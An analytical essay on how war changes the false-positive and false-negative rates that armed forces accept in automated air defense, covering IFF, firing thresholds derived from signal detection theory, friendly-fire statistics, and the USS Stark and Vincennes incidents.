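# How wartime pressure changes the error rates institutions accept in automated systems

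## Errors in automated weapons and the decisions that accept them

Armed forces use automated systems to detect, identify and attack targets. Air defense relies heavily on them because a crew may have less than two minutes between the first radar contact and a missile launch. The systems and their operators can produce a false positive, by treating a friend, a neutral, a civilian or nothing at all as an enemy, or a false negative, by failing to recognise or stop a real enemy. A false positive that leads to an attack on one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, or friendly fire.

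War brings more of these errors, for two possible reasons. First, war puts many more aircraft and weapons into the same sky, so a force that errs at the same rate as before will still kill more of its own people. Second, a force at war may accept errors it would reject in peace, by buying less accurate equipment, skipping tests, or letting crews fire on weaker evidence. Only the second reason involves a change in the institution's standard. Telling the two apart requires knowing where in the process errors arise and how people count them.

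### From radar contact to launch

The Office of Technology Assessment, which then did research for the US Congress, found in *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) that mechanical malfunction alone causes very few friendly-fire incidents. In almost all of them, someone fires deliberately because they mistakenly believe the target is hostile. The office divided an attack into detection, classification, the decision to attack and the attack itself. Correct information at any one of these steps could have prevented most of the incidents.

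The steps in firing the Patriot, the US Army's missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, follow each other quickly. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, lists roughly 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile.

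Detection begins with a radar echo, which the computer uses to build a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. Interference can create a track where nothing is flying. Radar can also lose an aircraft behind a mountain or merge it with another one nearby, and when a separate echo reappears, the operator no longer knows which airfield the aircraft came from.

Next the computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. If it classifies a friendly jet as a missile, the false positive occurs before anyone has considered whose jet it is. Enemy missiles carry no friendly identification equipment, so the crew will expect radio silence from the object and will take silence as confirmation that it is a missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls such software "brittle", an engineers' term meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous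 situations. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

In the identification step, the crew determines whose object it is, largely by using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An interrogator beside the radar sends a coded radio query toward the target, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. In the Mark XII system, which US forces used for decades, the query is sent at 1.03 gigahertz and the reply at 1.09 gigahertz. In Mode 4, an encrypted setting, the transponder replies only to queries with a valid code.

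A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it is hostile, since the aircraft may be neutral or its transponder may be faulty, jammed or off. According to the chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they had switched off their transponders on entering enemy airspace, fearing that a query would trigger a reply and reveal their position. Replies from aircraft flying close together can also garble each other, which FlightGlobal listed among the weaknesses of the Mark XII. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) describe a Tornado crew who did not know their IFF had failed and so had no reason to take precautions. False negatives also arise, because an enemy who records or guesses a valid reply can pass as a friend.

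Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, adds another safeguard, a last query just before firing that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. After joint trials in 2013, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) reported in *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* that the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis ships both still needed to improve their use of this safeguard.

After the crew decides to fire, the target may be out of range or the missile may miss, and either is a false negative. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, but modern weapons nearly always go where the crew aims them, and the first shot is often fatal.

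### Who may fire, and on what evidence

The decision to fire depends on the machine's mode and the crew's orders. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. If the crew is unsure or distracted and does nothing, the system lets an enemy through in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it shoots down an aircraft because of a wrong track. Ballistic missiles make automatic mode hard to avoid. One of the Iraqi missiles in Bertuccelli's slides was in the air for only three to four minutes, and Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too quick for direct human control.

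Automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends, reduces the difference between semi-automatic and automatic modes. A crew that approves every recommendation is using semi-automatic mode in name only. Hawley goes further and argues that any automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Rules of engagement are the orders that set when, and at what, a force may fire. They matter most when nobody can identify a target, because they determine whether a crew presumes it friendly or hostile until proven otherwise. They therefore set the firing threshold, which is how strong the evidence that a target is hostile must be before a crew or machine fires. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* defines the short commands NATO forces use for this. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.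 Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at confirmed enemies, and under "weapons hold", only when under attack or on a formal order. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, the right of self-defense is inherent in all such rules. A crew on weapons hold can therefore still shoot down a friend it mistakes for an attacker.

Armed forces decide whether to presume that an unidentified aircraft is hostile or friendly based on what they stand to lose. An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target, and in wartime the US Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) also put the burden of proof on the aircraft. Defenders of a wide area with several layers of fighters and missiles can presume that an aircraft is friendly unless shown otherwise, since an intruder that gets past one layer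 will meet the next.

Strict firing rules can also have drawbacks. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders kept the Patriot on permanent weapons hold against aircraft. No ground unit shot down a friendly aircraft, despite numerous violations of the Army's air defense areas, but the Patriot also played essentially no part in defending against aircraft. Press accounts after the war alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down a US jet. The Pentagon was not certain what had brought down the jet but thought a surface-to-air missile was more likely.

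### One set of mistakes, several error rates

A force can make its error rate look high or low by choosing what to divide the errors by. For example, a hypothetical missile battery watches 1,000 friendly flights a day and mistakenly fires on three of them. It stops nine in ten enemy attacks. The table compares a day of 10 enemy attacks with a day of 100.

| | Light attack | Heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
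| Friendly flights | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Enemy attacks | 10 | 100 |
| Shots at enemies | 9 | 90 |
| Shots at friends | 3 | 3 |
| Share of all engagements that hit friends | 25% | 3.2% |
| Shots at friends per 1,000 friendly flights | 3 | 3 |
| Shots at friends per 100 enemy attacks | 30 | 3 |

The battery is equally accurate on both days and fires on the same number of friendly crews. Yet its error rate per engagement falls from one in four to about one in thirty, only because the base rate, the share of observed objects that are hostile, rises from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. An officer who reports errors per engagement would see a great improvement, even though a friendly pilot's risk on each flight is unchanged.

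Error rates from real wars also vary widely depending on what the errors are counted against. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war were mistaken shootdowns. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in that war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged by early October in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Friendly fire accounts for three of the 81, under 4 percent, but also for three of the four F-15E fighters listed as total losses.

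The choice of what to compare friendly-fire deaths with can reflect a judgment about what a war is worth. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, but those 35 deaths equal well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more enemy dead. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the comparison with enemy losses was more fitting in a war against an equal, where relative attrition helps decide who wins, and the comparison with one's own losses was more fitting where victory is less in doubt. That position is reasonable, but it means that as the stakes rise, the preferred measure shifts to one that makes friendly fire look small.

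### Four decisions that accept error

An acceptance decision allows an institution to use a system despite known or suspected errors. Institutions make these decisions at four points: when they set performance requirements, decide how much testing to require, write the rules for firing, and judge a mistake afterward.

In operational testing, a system's real users try it under realistic conditions. DOT&E's *2022 Annual Report* describes the purpose as finding out whether equipment will be effective in the hands of the people who fight with it. The armed services sponsoring the equipment draw up the criteria that testers use, as DOT&E explained in 2005. In *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from around 2009, DOT&E recorded false targets, identities that jumped from one track to another, and reliability below the required threshold. By July 2012 the Mode 5 components had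 met their thresholds and the Navy approved full production, though DOT&E still wanted proof that software fixes worked and that the equipment worked with other systems. A passing result alone does not show whether engineers improved a product or officials lowered its threshold.

DOT&E reported that the Navy had already approved initial production based on an under-resourced assessment and without an approved test plan. The office warned that some of the equipment might not be effective at preventing fratricide. Approving production on this basis means accepting an unknown error rate, which is different from accepting a high one, although the crews who later depend on the equipment may not notice the difference.

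Rules for firing seldom mention error explicitly. *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on air and missile threats, does so in a passage on attacks against unexpected targets. A unit that cannot coordinate such an attack with neighbouring forces may still carry it out in exceptional circumstances if it has approval, with its commander "assuming the increased risk of friendly fire".

Officials choose what to call a mistake, and the label affects how it is later judged and counted. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three F-15Es. The same statement thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their efforts. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another US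 aircraft. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, took that as confirmation of friendly fire, but Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reported that the Pentagon would not use the term. Neither case is good evidence about automation, because another crewed aircraft downed the F-16 and, according to reports in *United States F-15C/E Fleet Update* (2026), a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down the F-15Es.

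### Why errors rise in war

Three things can push the number of errors up: more encounters, worse performance by people and machines, and greater tolerance.

When errors increase only because there are more encounters, the count rises while the rate per friendly flight stays the same. If the hypothetical battery watches 5,000 friendly flights instead of 1,000, it will fire on 15 friendly aircraft instead of three, with no change in anyone's skill or orders. The Defense Science Board reasoned similarly about Iraq, where 41,000 flights passed among some 60 Patriot units. There were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small probability of failure could produce a shootdown.

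Crews perform worse in combat because it is confusing and frightening. In US tank exercises, friendly fire became rarer as the range shortened and targets became easier to recognise, but it became common again at very short range, where crews fought in a melee. Enemy jamming can also degrade the machines. If the rules for firing stay the same, crews who become worse at telling friends from enemies will more often fire on friends and fail to fire on enemies.

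The simplest way to tolerate more error is to lower the firing threshold, which raises false positives and reduces false negatives. This pattern alone does not prove that an institution made a choice. In training, air defense gunners who had just come under mock attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had ordered them to. Attributing the change to the institution requires dated documents showing a new weapons order, a waived test, or a relaxed specification, preferably with a record of what the officials who signed them knew.

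Documents matter all the more because a decision to tolerate more errors can look like poor performance. When officials skip a test and field a less accurate machine, both kinds of error rise, just as they do when crews are tired or the enemy is jamming. It is also hard to assign each cause a separate share of the errors. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that better knowledge of the battlefield might prevent 75 percent of friendly fire and better identification might also prevent 75 percent, because many incidents happen only when both fail. Similarly, a single shootdown may require a crowded sky, a broken transponder and a permissive order.

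How much error the same force accepted before the war is the hardest thing to establish. Mode 4 performed very poorly in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had already shown the problem. Its members were puzzled that it had never gained enough support for a lasting fix. An earlier Defense Science Board task force had looked at combat identification and concluded that there was "no crisis". A mistaken shot in an exercise kills nobody, so a force can tolerate a high error rate for years without having to defend it. Comparing wartime practice with peacetime regulations would therefore exaggerate what war changed, and it would be fairer to compare it with the error rate the force already accepted in exercises.

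## Why a rational firing threshold falls in war

A force may fire on weaker evidence in war than in peace even if it values its own people as much as before. The best firing threshold depends on how many of the tracks on the radar are hostile and on how much harm each kind of error does, and war changes both. Analysts can use signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, to calculate how far the threshold should move. The result is also a benchmark for judging whether a force at war tolerates more error than its situation justifies.

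### Deriving the rule

The theory reduces all the evidence about a track to one number, x, on a scale from friendly-looking to hostile-looking. For an aircraft, x might combine speed, course, altitude and the reply to an IFF query. Enemies tend to score higher than friends, but the two groups overlap, so no cutoff separates them perfectly. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) treats deciding whether a plane means to attack a ship as the same kind of problem as medical diagnosis. In its illustration, a radiologist who follows up when the chance of cancer is 2 percent, instead of 5 percent, finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but also alarms 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. Moving the cutoff always reduces one error by increasing the other, and only better evidence reduces both.

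The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an enemy is than a friend to produce it. If 6 percent of enemies and 0.1 percent of friends produce a certain reading, the reading's likelihood ratio is 60.

A crew looking at a track can fire or hold. Firing is a mistake only if the track is friendly, so the expected loss from firing is the probability of a friend times the cost of a false positive. The expected loss from holding is the probability of an enemy times the cost of a false negative. The crew should fire when holding has the larger expected loss:

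P(enemy | x) × cost of a false negative > P(friend | x) × cost of a false positive

By Bayes's theorem, the odds that a track is hostile equal the odds before anyone looked at the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(enemy | x) / P(friend | x) = (hostile tracks / friendly tracks) × likelihood ratio

Putting the second line into the first and rearranging gives the firing rule:

**likelihood ratio > (friendly tracks / hostile tracks) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)**

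Each cost here is how much worse the error is than the right decision about the same track. If an enemy bomber would probably survive the shot anyway, the cost of holding fire is lower. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives an equation for the average payoff of any cutoff. It adds up the payoffs of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, weighted by how often each occurs. The cutoff that maximises this average satisfies the same rule.

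### What war does to the base rate and the costs

In peacetime, nearly everything on an air defense radar is friendly or neutral. Once an enemy attacks, a larger share of contacts is hostile, so a crew should require less evidence before firing. People make this adjustment in the laboratory without being told to. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* (2022), participants' average criterion, a measure of how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target, was 0.57 when targets were rare and 0.21 when they were frequent.

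The threshold depends on the ratio a particular weapon faces, and in some wars that ratio moves the other way. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), the full study containing the chapter *Avoiding Fratricide*, says that in the 1991 Gulf War the coalition won control of the air so quickly that it could use very restrictive rules. With hardly any Iraqi aircraft flying, the rule calls for a high threshold against aircraft even during a war. The permanent weapons hold on the Patriot fits that prediction.

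War also makes a false negative more dangerous. An intruder missed in war may drop bombs, whereas in peacetime it may only violate a border. Tank crews who shoot first have a substantial advantage, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, so a crew that hesitates over an unidentified tank risks being killed.

False positives also become more harmful in war. After a friendly-fire incident, soldiers lose confidence in their leaders, hesitate to operate in poor visibility and become less aggressive, and killing allies can strain a coalition. This change in harm justifies a lower threshold only if the harm from false negatives grows faster than the harm from false positives. That is likely when an attack could destroy a ship or a city, but it is a judgment about a particular war.

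### A worked example

Suppose that friends' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Enemies' scores follow a curve of the same shape with an average of 4, so the two groups lie four standard deviations apart. Dividing the height of the enemy curve by the height of the friendly curve at any score x gives a likelihood ratio of e^(4x − 8). If the rule requires a likelihood ratio of R, the cutoff is:

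x = 2 + ln(R) / 4

Suppose that in peacetime there are 10,000 friendly tracks for every enemy track and both errors do equal harm. Then R is 10,000, its natural logarithm is 9.21, and the cutoff is 4.30. Only about eight friends in a million score above it. Because the cutoff is slightly above the average enemy score, 62 percent of enemies get through. Even so, friends are so numerous that firing more readily would do more harm through false positives than it would prevent by stopping more enemies.

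Suppose that in war there are 100 friends for every enemy and a false negative does five times as much harm as a false positive. Then R is 100 × 1/5, or 20, its logarithm is 3.00, and the cutoff is 2.75. Friends now score above the cutoff 0.3 percent of the time, and enemies score below it 11 percent of the time. A friendly track is about 350 times as likely to be fired on as before, although the equipment and crew are no less accurate. Most of the increase comes from the change in the base rate, which alone would raise the false positive rate roughly a hundredfold, to 0.08 percent. The change in the relative harm of the two errors multiplies that rate by a little under four.

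Now suppose the enemy almost stops flying, leaving 4,000 friends for every enemy, roughly the ratio Patriot crews faced in Iraq in 2003. If nobody changes the threshold, the false positive rate is still 0.3 percent per friendly track, so the crew engages about 12 friends for each enemy present.

| | Peace | War | 4,000 friends per enemy, wartime threshold kept | 4,000 friends per enemy, threshold recalculated |
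|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false negative (false positive = 1) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio required | 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 800 |
| Cutoff | 4.30 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| False positives per friendly track | 0.0008% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.012% |
| Enemies let through | 62% | 11% | 11% | 37% |
| Friends engaged per enemy present | 0.08 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.5 |

A threshold that was right for a heavy attack can be worse than no defense once the attack is over. If one false positive counts as one unit of loss, the crew that keeps the wartime threshold loses about 12.5 units per enemy, 12 from firing on friends and 0.5 from the few enemies who get through. It would lose 5 units per enemy if it switched the weapon off, and 2.3 if it recalculated the threshold.

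The tiny peacetime rate is unreliable because it depends on the far tail of a bell curve. In practice, a friendly track sometimes looks exactly like an enemy one, for instance when a transponder fails and the software also misclassifies the track. If that happened to one friendly track in 10,000, the peacetime false positive rate would be more than five times as high at the same cutoff, while the wartime rate would hardly change. The increase from peace to war would then be about 65-fold instead of 350-fold. That is still large, but the exact multiple depends on rare failures that are hard to measure.

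### Less time makes the evidence weaker

The gap of four standard deviations depends on how long the crew can observe. Each radar sweep and IFF reply adds information, and if the observations are independent, the gap grows with the square root of their number. A crew with a quarter of the time has half the gap, or two standard deviations. If the wartime base rate and the harm from each kind of error stay the same, the best cutoff becomes 2.50. The false positive rate doubles to 0.6 percent, and the share of enemies let through rises from 11 to 69 percent.

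Few commanders would accept that second figure. If they still insist on stopping nine enemies in ten, the crew has to lower its cutoff to 0.75 and fire on about 23 percent of friendly aircraft. Time pressure is therefore more dangerous to friendly aircraft than the rule alone suggests, because commanders may hold on to the success rate they had with better evidence. Extra time helps only to a limited extent, because repeated looks at one aircraft are seldom independent. A dead transponder, for example, won't reply however often the crew queries it.

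The Office of Technology Assessment found that crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors in air defense exercises. A crew firing the Vulcan, a short-range anti-aircraft gun, cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, when there is no time for another look. A missile crew that detects the same jet farther away can hold fire and query it again, an option the firing rule leaves out.

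If false positives rise while false negatives fall, a force has lowered its cutoff, but its evidence may also have weakened. Swets and colleagues warn that telling whether two pairs of error rates reflect the same accuracy requires the whole curve of possible trade-offs between the two errors. An investigator who counts only the friendly aircraft a battery shot down lacks even the false negatives for that period, and has no second pair of rates to compare.

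### When strict rules cost more lives

The Office of Technology Assessment applied similar reasoning to casualties. As a force tightens its rules for firing, it loses fewer people to friendly fire but more to the enemy, who survives longer and shoots back, so total casualties first fall and then rise. The office concluded that trying to eliminate friendly fire would probably be counterproductive. It supported this with a schematic curve and no data, so its argument shows that rules can be too strict but not at what point they become so.

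Some officers specified what share of their men they would accept losing to their own side's artillery. An infantry officer who served in Vietnam described accepting casualties of up to 5 percent from friendly artillery during an assault. He reasoned that losing 5 percent to his own guns and 5 percent to the enemy was better than lifting the barrage early and losing 15 percent to the enemy. But the 15 percent was his own estimate, and he had a strong motive to believe in a practice he was already following. In the First World War, French commanders reportedly held that infantry who lost fewer than 10 percent of their men to French shells were not following the barrage closely enough.

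Fear of hitting friends also gave the enemy openings. At the Battle of Cape Esperance in October 1942, American cruisers fired on their own destroyer Duncan, and the admiral then ordered a ceasefire because he could no longer tell which ships were his. The guns stopped for four minutes, twice as long as one of his heavy cruisers had taken to fire 80 eight-inch shells at the start of the battle. In January 1945, German tanks near the town of Osheim held their fire until an American barrage began, so that the Americans would think their own shells were falling short and call off the guns. The trick worked, and the American division later ordered its gunners to finish planned barrages whatever the forward units reported, an order the office thought might have caused friendly fire afterward.

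The study did not favour loose rules in every case. In the Gulf War, many crews who hit friendly forces had fired quickly although they were in no immediate danger and could have taken longer. The office suggested that stricter rules might reduce total American casualties where US forces can see and shoot farther than their enemy. But it added that a slower advance might have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement. Even when a crew can safely wait, the delay may therefore do harm elsewhere on the battlefield.

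### How large friendly-fire losses have been

Friendly fire appears to cause too many casualties for commanders to safely ignore it when setting rules. Military writers long put its share at 2 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment found a much higher share wherever casualties had been examined closely, and suggested that 15 to 20 percent might be normal. Its figures in the table use the US Army's narrower definition, which excludes pure accidents. The figures for Vietnam and the Gulf are exceptions, because those counts used other methods.

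| Campaign | Casualties examined | Share of deaths | Share of wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 11% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | at least 10% | at least 11% of all casualties |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 615 | 24% | 15% |

These surveys refute the 2 percent figure, but they are a poor basis for a general rate. A battalion doctor compiled the New Georgia and Burma figures from his own unit, and all the Second World War data come from jungle fighting, where soldiers often did not know their own position. The Vietnam figure counts only wounds from four types of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands, so it is a minimum. On Bougainville, the share of deaths attributed to friendly fire rises from 15 to 24 percent when only the men whose bodies doctors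 examined most carefully are counted. Either closer examination finds more friendly fire or those men were unrepresentative.

Better detection also makes the Gulf War look worse compared with earlier wars. Only US tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave traces on whatever they hit, so investigators could identify friendly-fire victims who in 1944 would have been recorded as killed by the enemy. The table therefore doesn't show that tolerance for friendly fire rose between 1943 and 1991.

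The percentages also do not measure firing thresholds. Most of these casualties came from ground fighting, including artillery aimed at the wrong place. In a US Army analysis of 58 cases of direct fire, meaning fire at targets the shooter could see, misidentification accounted for 26 percent and poor coordination for 45 percent. The surveys do show that false positives cause enough harm to belong in the calculation.

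Figures for air defense are weaker still. During the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Egyptian air defenses shot down an estimated 45 to 60 of their own aircraft and only about 35 to 45 Israeli ones, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) does not list friendly fire in its table of 515 lost Arab aircraft. It attributes 334 to air combat, 100 to Israeli ground fire and 22 to other causes, which leaves 59 unexplained. The Egyptian estimate is possible but shaky, because nearly all of those 59 would have to be Egyptian aircraft hit by Egyptian crews, unless Israel took credit for some of the friendly-fire losses. In a survey of 843 Israeli tank commanders and crewmen, 118, or 14 percent, said that friendly aircraft had attacked them.

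Even if Egypt shot down more of its own aircraft than Israel's, its firing threshold was not necessarily too low. The CIA judged that Arab air defenses protected their armies much less by destroying aircraft than by disrupting Israeli attacks, as pilots stayed high and bombed less accurately. Kills are therefore a bad measure of what a force gains by firing readily. That gain would also have to be weighed against the missions that Egyptian pilots flew badly, or not at all, for fear of their own missiles.

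### Justified tolerance and error

A lower threshold is justified when the people who set it use the ratio of friends to enemies that their weapon actually encounters, count the harm to everyone affected, and change the threshold when the ratio or the harm changes. If they fail to do any of these, the force accepts more false positives than its own aims require.

The base rate is easy to get wrong. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) examined how much evidence scientists should demand before accepting a hypothesis, and concluded that setting this threshold requires base rates as well as the consequences of error. A commander who considers only how catastrophic a missile strike on the capital would be has ignored how likely one is. People also tend to overestimate rare events, as Lynn and colleagues note, so when attacks are rare, a commander may overestimate the chance that an aircraft is hostile.

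A recent attack is some evidence that another is coming, so gunners have some reason to expect more enemies after a raid. But they should revise that expectation when they get better information. On 11 July 1943, 144 transport aircraft flew about 2,000 American paratroopers to Sicily, hours after German bombers had struck the beachhead. The ships and ground forces had received warning of the drop, so every gunner should have known that, for that hour, the aircraft overhead were overwhelmingly likely to be friendly. But when one machine gunner opened fire, others joined in, and together they shot down 23 transports and killed 141 men.

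Crews can also count an expectation twice, once as the base rate and again in how they interpret what they see. In May 1941, British torpedo planes hunting the German battleship Bismarck attacked HMS Sheffield, a British cruiser that looked nothing like it, but their torpedoes missed. The crews reasonably expected to find the Bismarck, which justified lowering the threshold somewhat, but the ship's appearance should then have counted strongly against an attack.

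It is less clear whether fear itself lowers the threshold. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021), participants used the objects they saw to judge whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Those under threat needed weaker evidence to conclude that they were in the factory they wanted to avoid, but not to conclude that they were in the one they wanted. By contrast, in *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, participants who faced a possible electric shock became slightly better at detecting targets but did not measurably change how much evidence they required. Neither experiment involved crews who could kill or die, so they offer only weak support for any claim that frightened gunners shoot too readily.

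A crew that undervalues harm to others will set the wrong threshold even when it has the base rate right. Suppose that the crew in the wartime example counts its own danger in full but gives a friendly pilot's life a tenth of its proper weight. It will act as if a false negative were 50 times as bad as a false positive, and the likelihood ratio it requires before firing will fall from 20 to 2. It will then let through 3 percent of enemies instead of 11 percent, but fire on 1.5 percent of friends instead of 0.3 percent. For each additional enemy it stops, it will engage about 17 additional friends, although by the force's own valuation stopping an enemy justifies engaging only five. The crew may believe that it is being careful. The same distortion arises when the people at risk are civilians whom nobody in the chain of command answers to.

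The last kind of error can begin with a sound decision. Commanders may loosen a firing rule after a damaging attack and leave it in force after the attacks stop. The crew in the example then engages 12 friends for every enemy by following an order that was once correct. The mistake is hard to see from inside the unit because the order itself has not changed.

Orders to fire seldom include a cost ratio, but an investigator can calculate the implied one by dividing the ratio of friends to enemies by the likelihood ratio at which crews actually fire. The result is the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive. A crew that fires at a likelihood ratio of 20 when there are 4,000 friends per enemy is acting as if letting one enemy through were as bad as shooting down 200 friends. A commander protecting a city from a nuclear missile might defend that ratio. If nobody in the force would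 defend it, the threshold is a mistake, regardless of the pressure on whoever set it.

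## How losses change the rules for firing

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter in the Persian Gulf hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles. The Stark never fired, and 37 of its sailors died. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

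It is only partly right that the false negative on the Stark led the Navy to lower its firing threshold, and that the lower threshold then led to the false positive on the Vincennes. The Stark's captain already had the authority to fire first, and US and Iranian forces had clashed several times before the Vincennes arrived.

### The Stark's unused authority

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and from 1984 both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. Iraq was almost an American ally. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account of the attack on the Stark, Iraqi jets had flown 330 missions against shipping in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, but had never attacked a US warship. They flew over American warships every day, so the Stark's officers had good reason to think the next Iraqi jet was harmless to them.

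The Stark's crew had more than an hour's warning of this jet. At 9:02 p.m. the officer on watch learned that it would pass within four nautical miles, and the jet's radar briefly locked on to the ship. A minute later a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait." At 9:05 the jet turned toward the ship, but the officer didn't notice until 9:07, as it launched its first missile. The crew made their first radio call at 9:08, and the missile hit at 9:09.

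A low base rate of attacks is a good reason not to shoot at an approaching aircraft, but the crew can still ask the pilot to identify himself, because a radio call takes almost no effort. Three days earlier, an Iraqi jet had approached the destroyer Coontz. The crew radioed the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the jet, and put a missile on the launcher. The jet never turned toward the ship.

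The Navy's inquiry found that the rules already allowed the Stark to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". Rear Admiral William Fogarty's later report on the Vincennes, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), quotes a standing order for the region: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The order appears to predate the attack on the Stark, since it is numbered 4000-85 and has a page dated September 1986.

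Captains therefore had permission to shoot first, but their superiors did not seem to expect it. Before May 1987, the regional command worried mainly about mines and political embarrassment, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been very embarrassing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the rules as revised after the attack "clarified" the existing authority and made it unambiguous that commanders were responsible for protecting their crews. In September 1987 the United States also warned all pilots in the region that ignoring a US ship's call could put their aircraft at risk.

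Captains also had a more personal reason to change. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, was "drummed out of the Navy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*. Whatever the written rules allowed, his successors now knew that a false negative could end their careers.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on or near the ship's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers pursued the gunboats, and the Vincennes and another US ship opened fire on them. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used.

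Tapes from the ship's computers allowed investigators to compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew believed.

| Minutes after takeoff | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or believed by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 nautical miles away, civilian IFF code | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 3 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | Military IFF code, possible F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet | F-14, to be engaged at 20 miles unless it turns away |
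| 5 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | One operator later recalled a descent; Rogers holds fire |
| 6 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Descending and gaining speed; Rogers decides to fire |
| 7 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | About 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |

The F-14 identification began with an IFF reading. Airliners reply to radio queries in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is purely military. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF equipment kept querying the area around the airfield because he had to move its range setting by hand to follow the aircraft. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered with Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated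 with Iranian F-14s. The sailor attributed the reply to the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

An officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also passed up his first chance to fire, at 20 miles, because the aircraft was emitting none of the radar signals expected of a fighter.

Reports then came in that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, though it never did so before the missiles hit. Fogarty suggested that a sailor may have read out the shrinking range as altitude, or may have unconsciously distorted the data because he was convinced he was watching an attack. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, gives a different explanation in his history *The Fog of War*. The ships' computers had first numbered the airliner 4474 and then renumbered it 4131. When Rogers asked about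 4474, that number belonged to a US Navy jet far away, and he received a correct report that it was descending toward its carrier.

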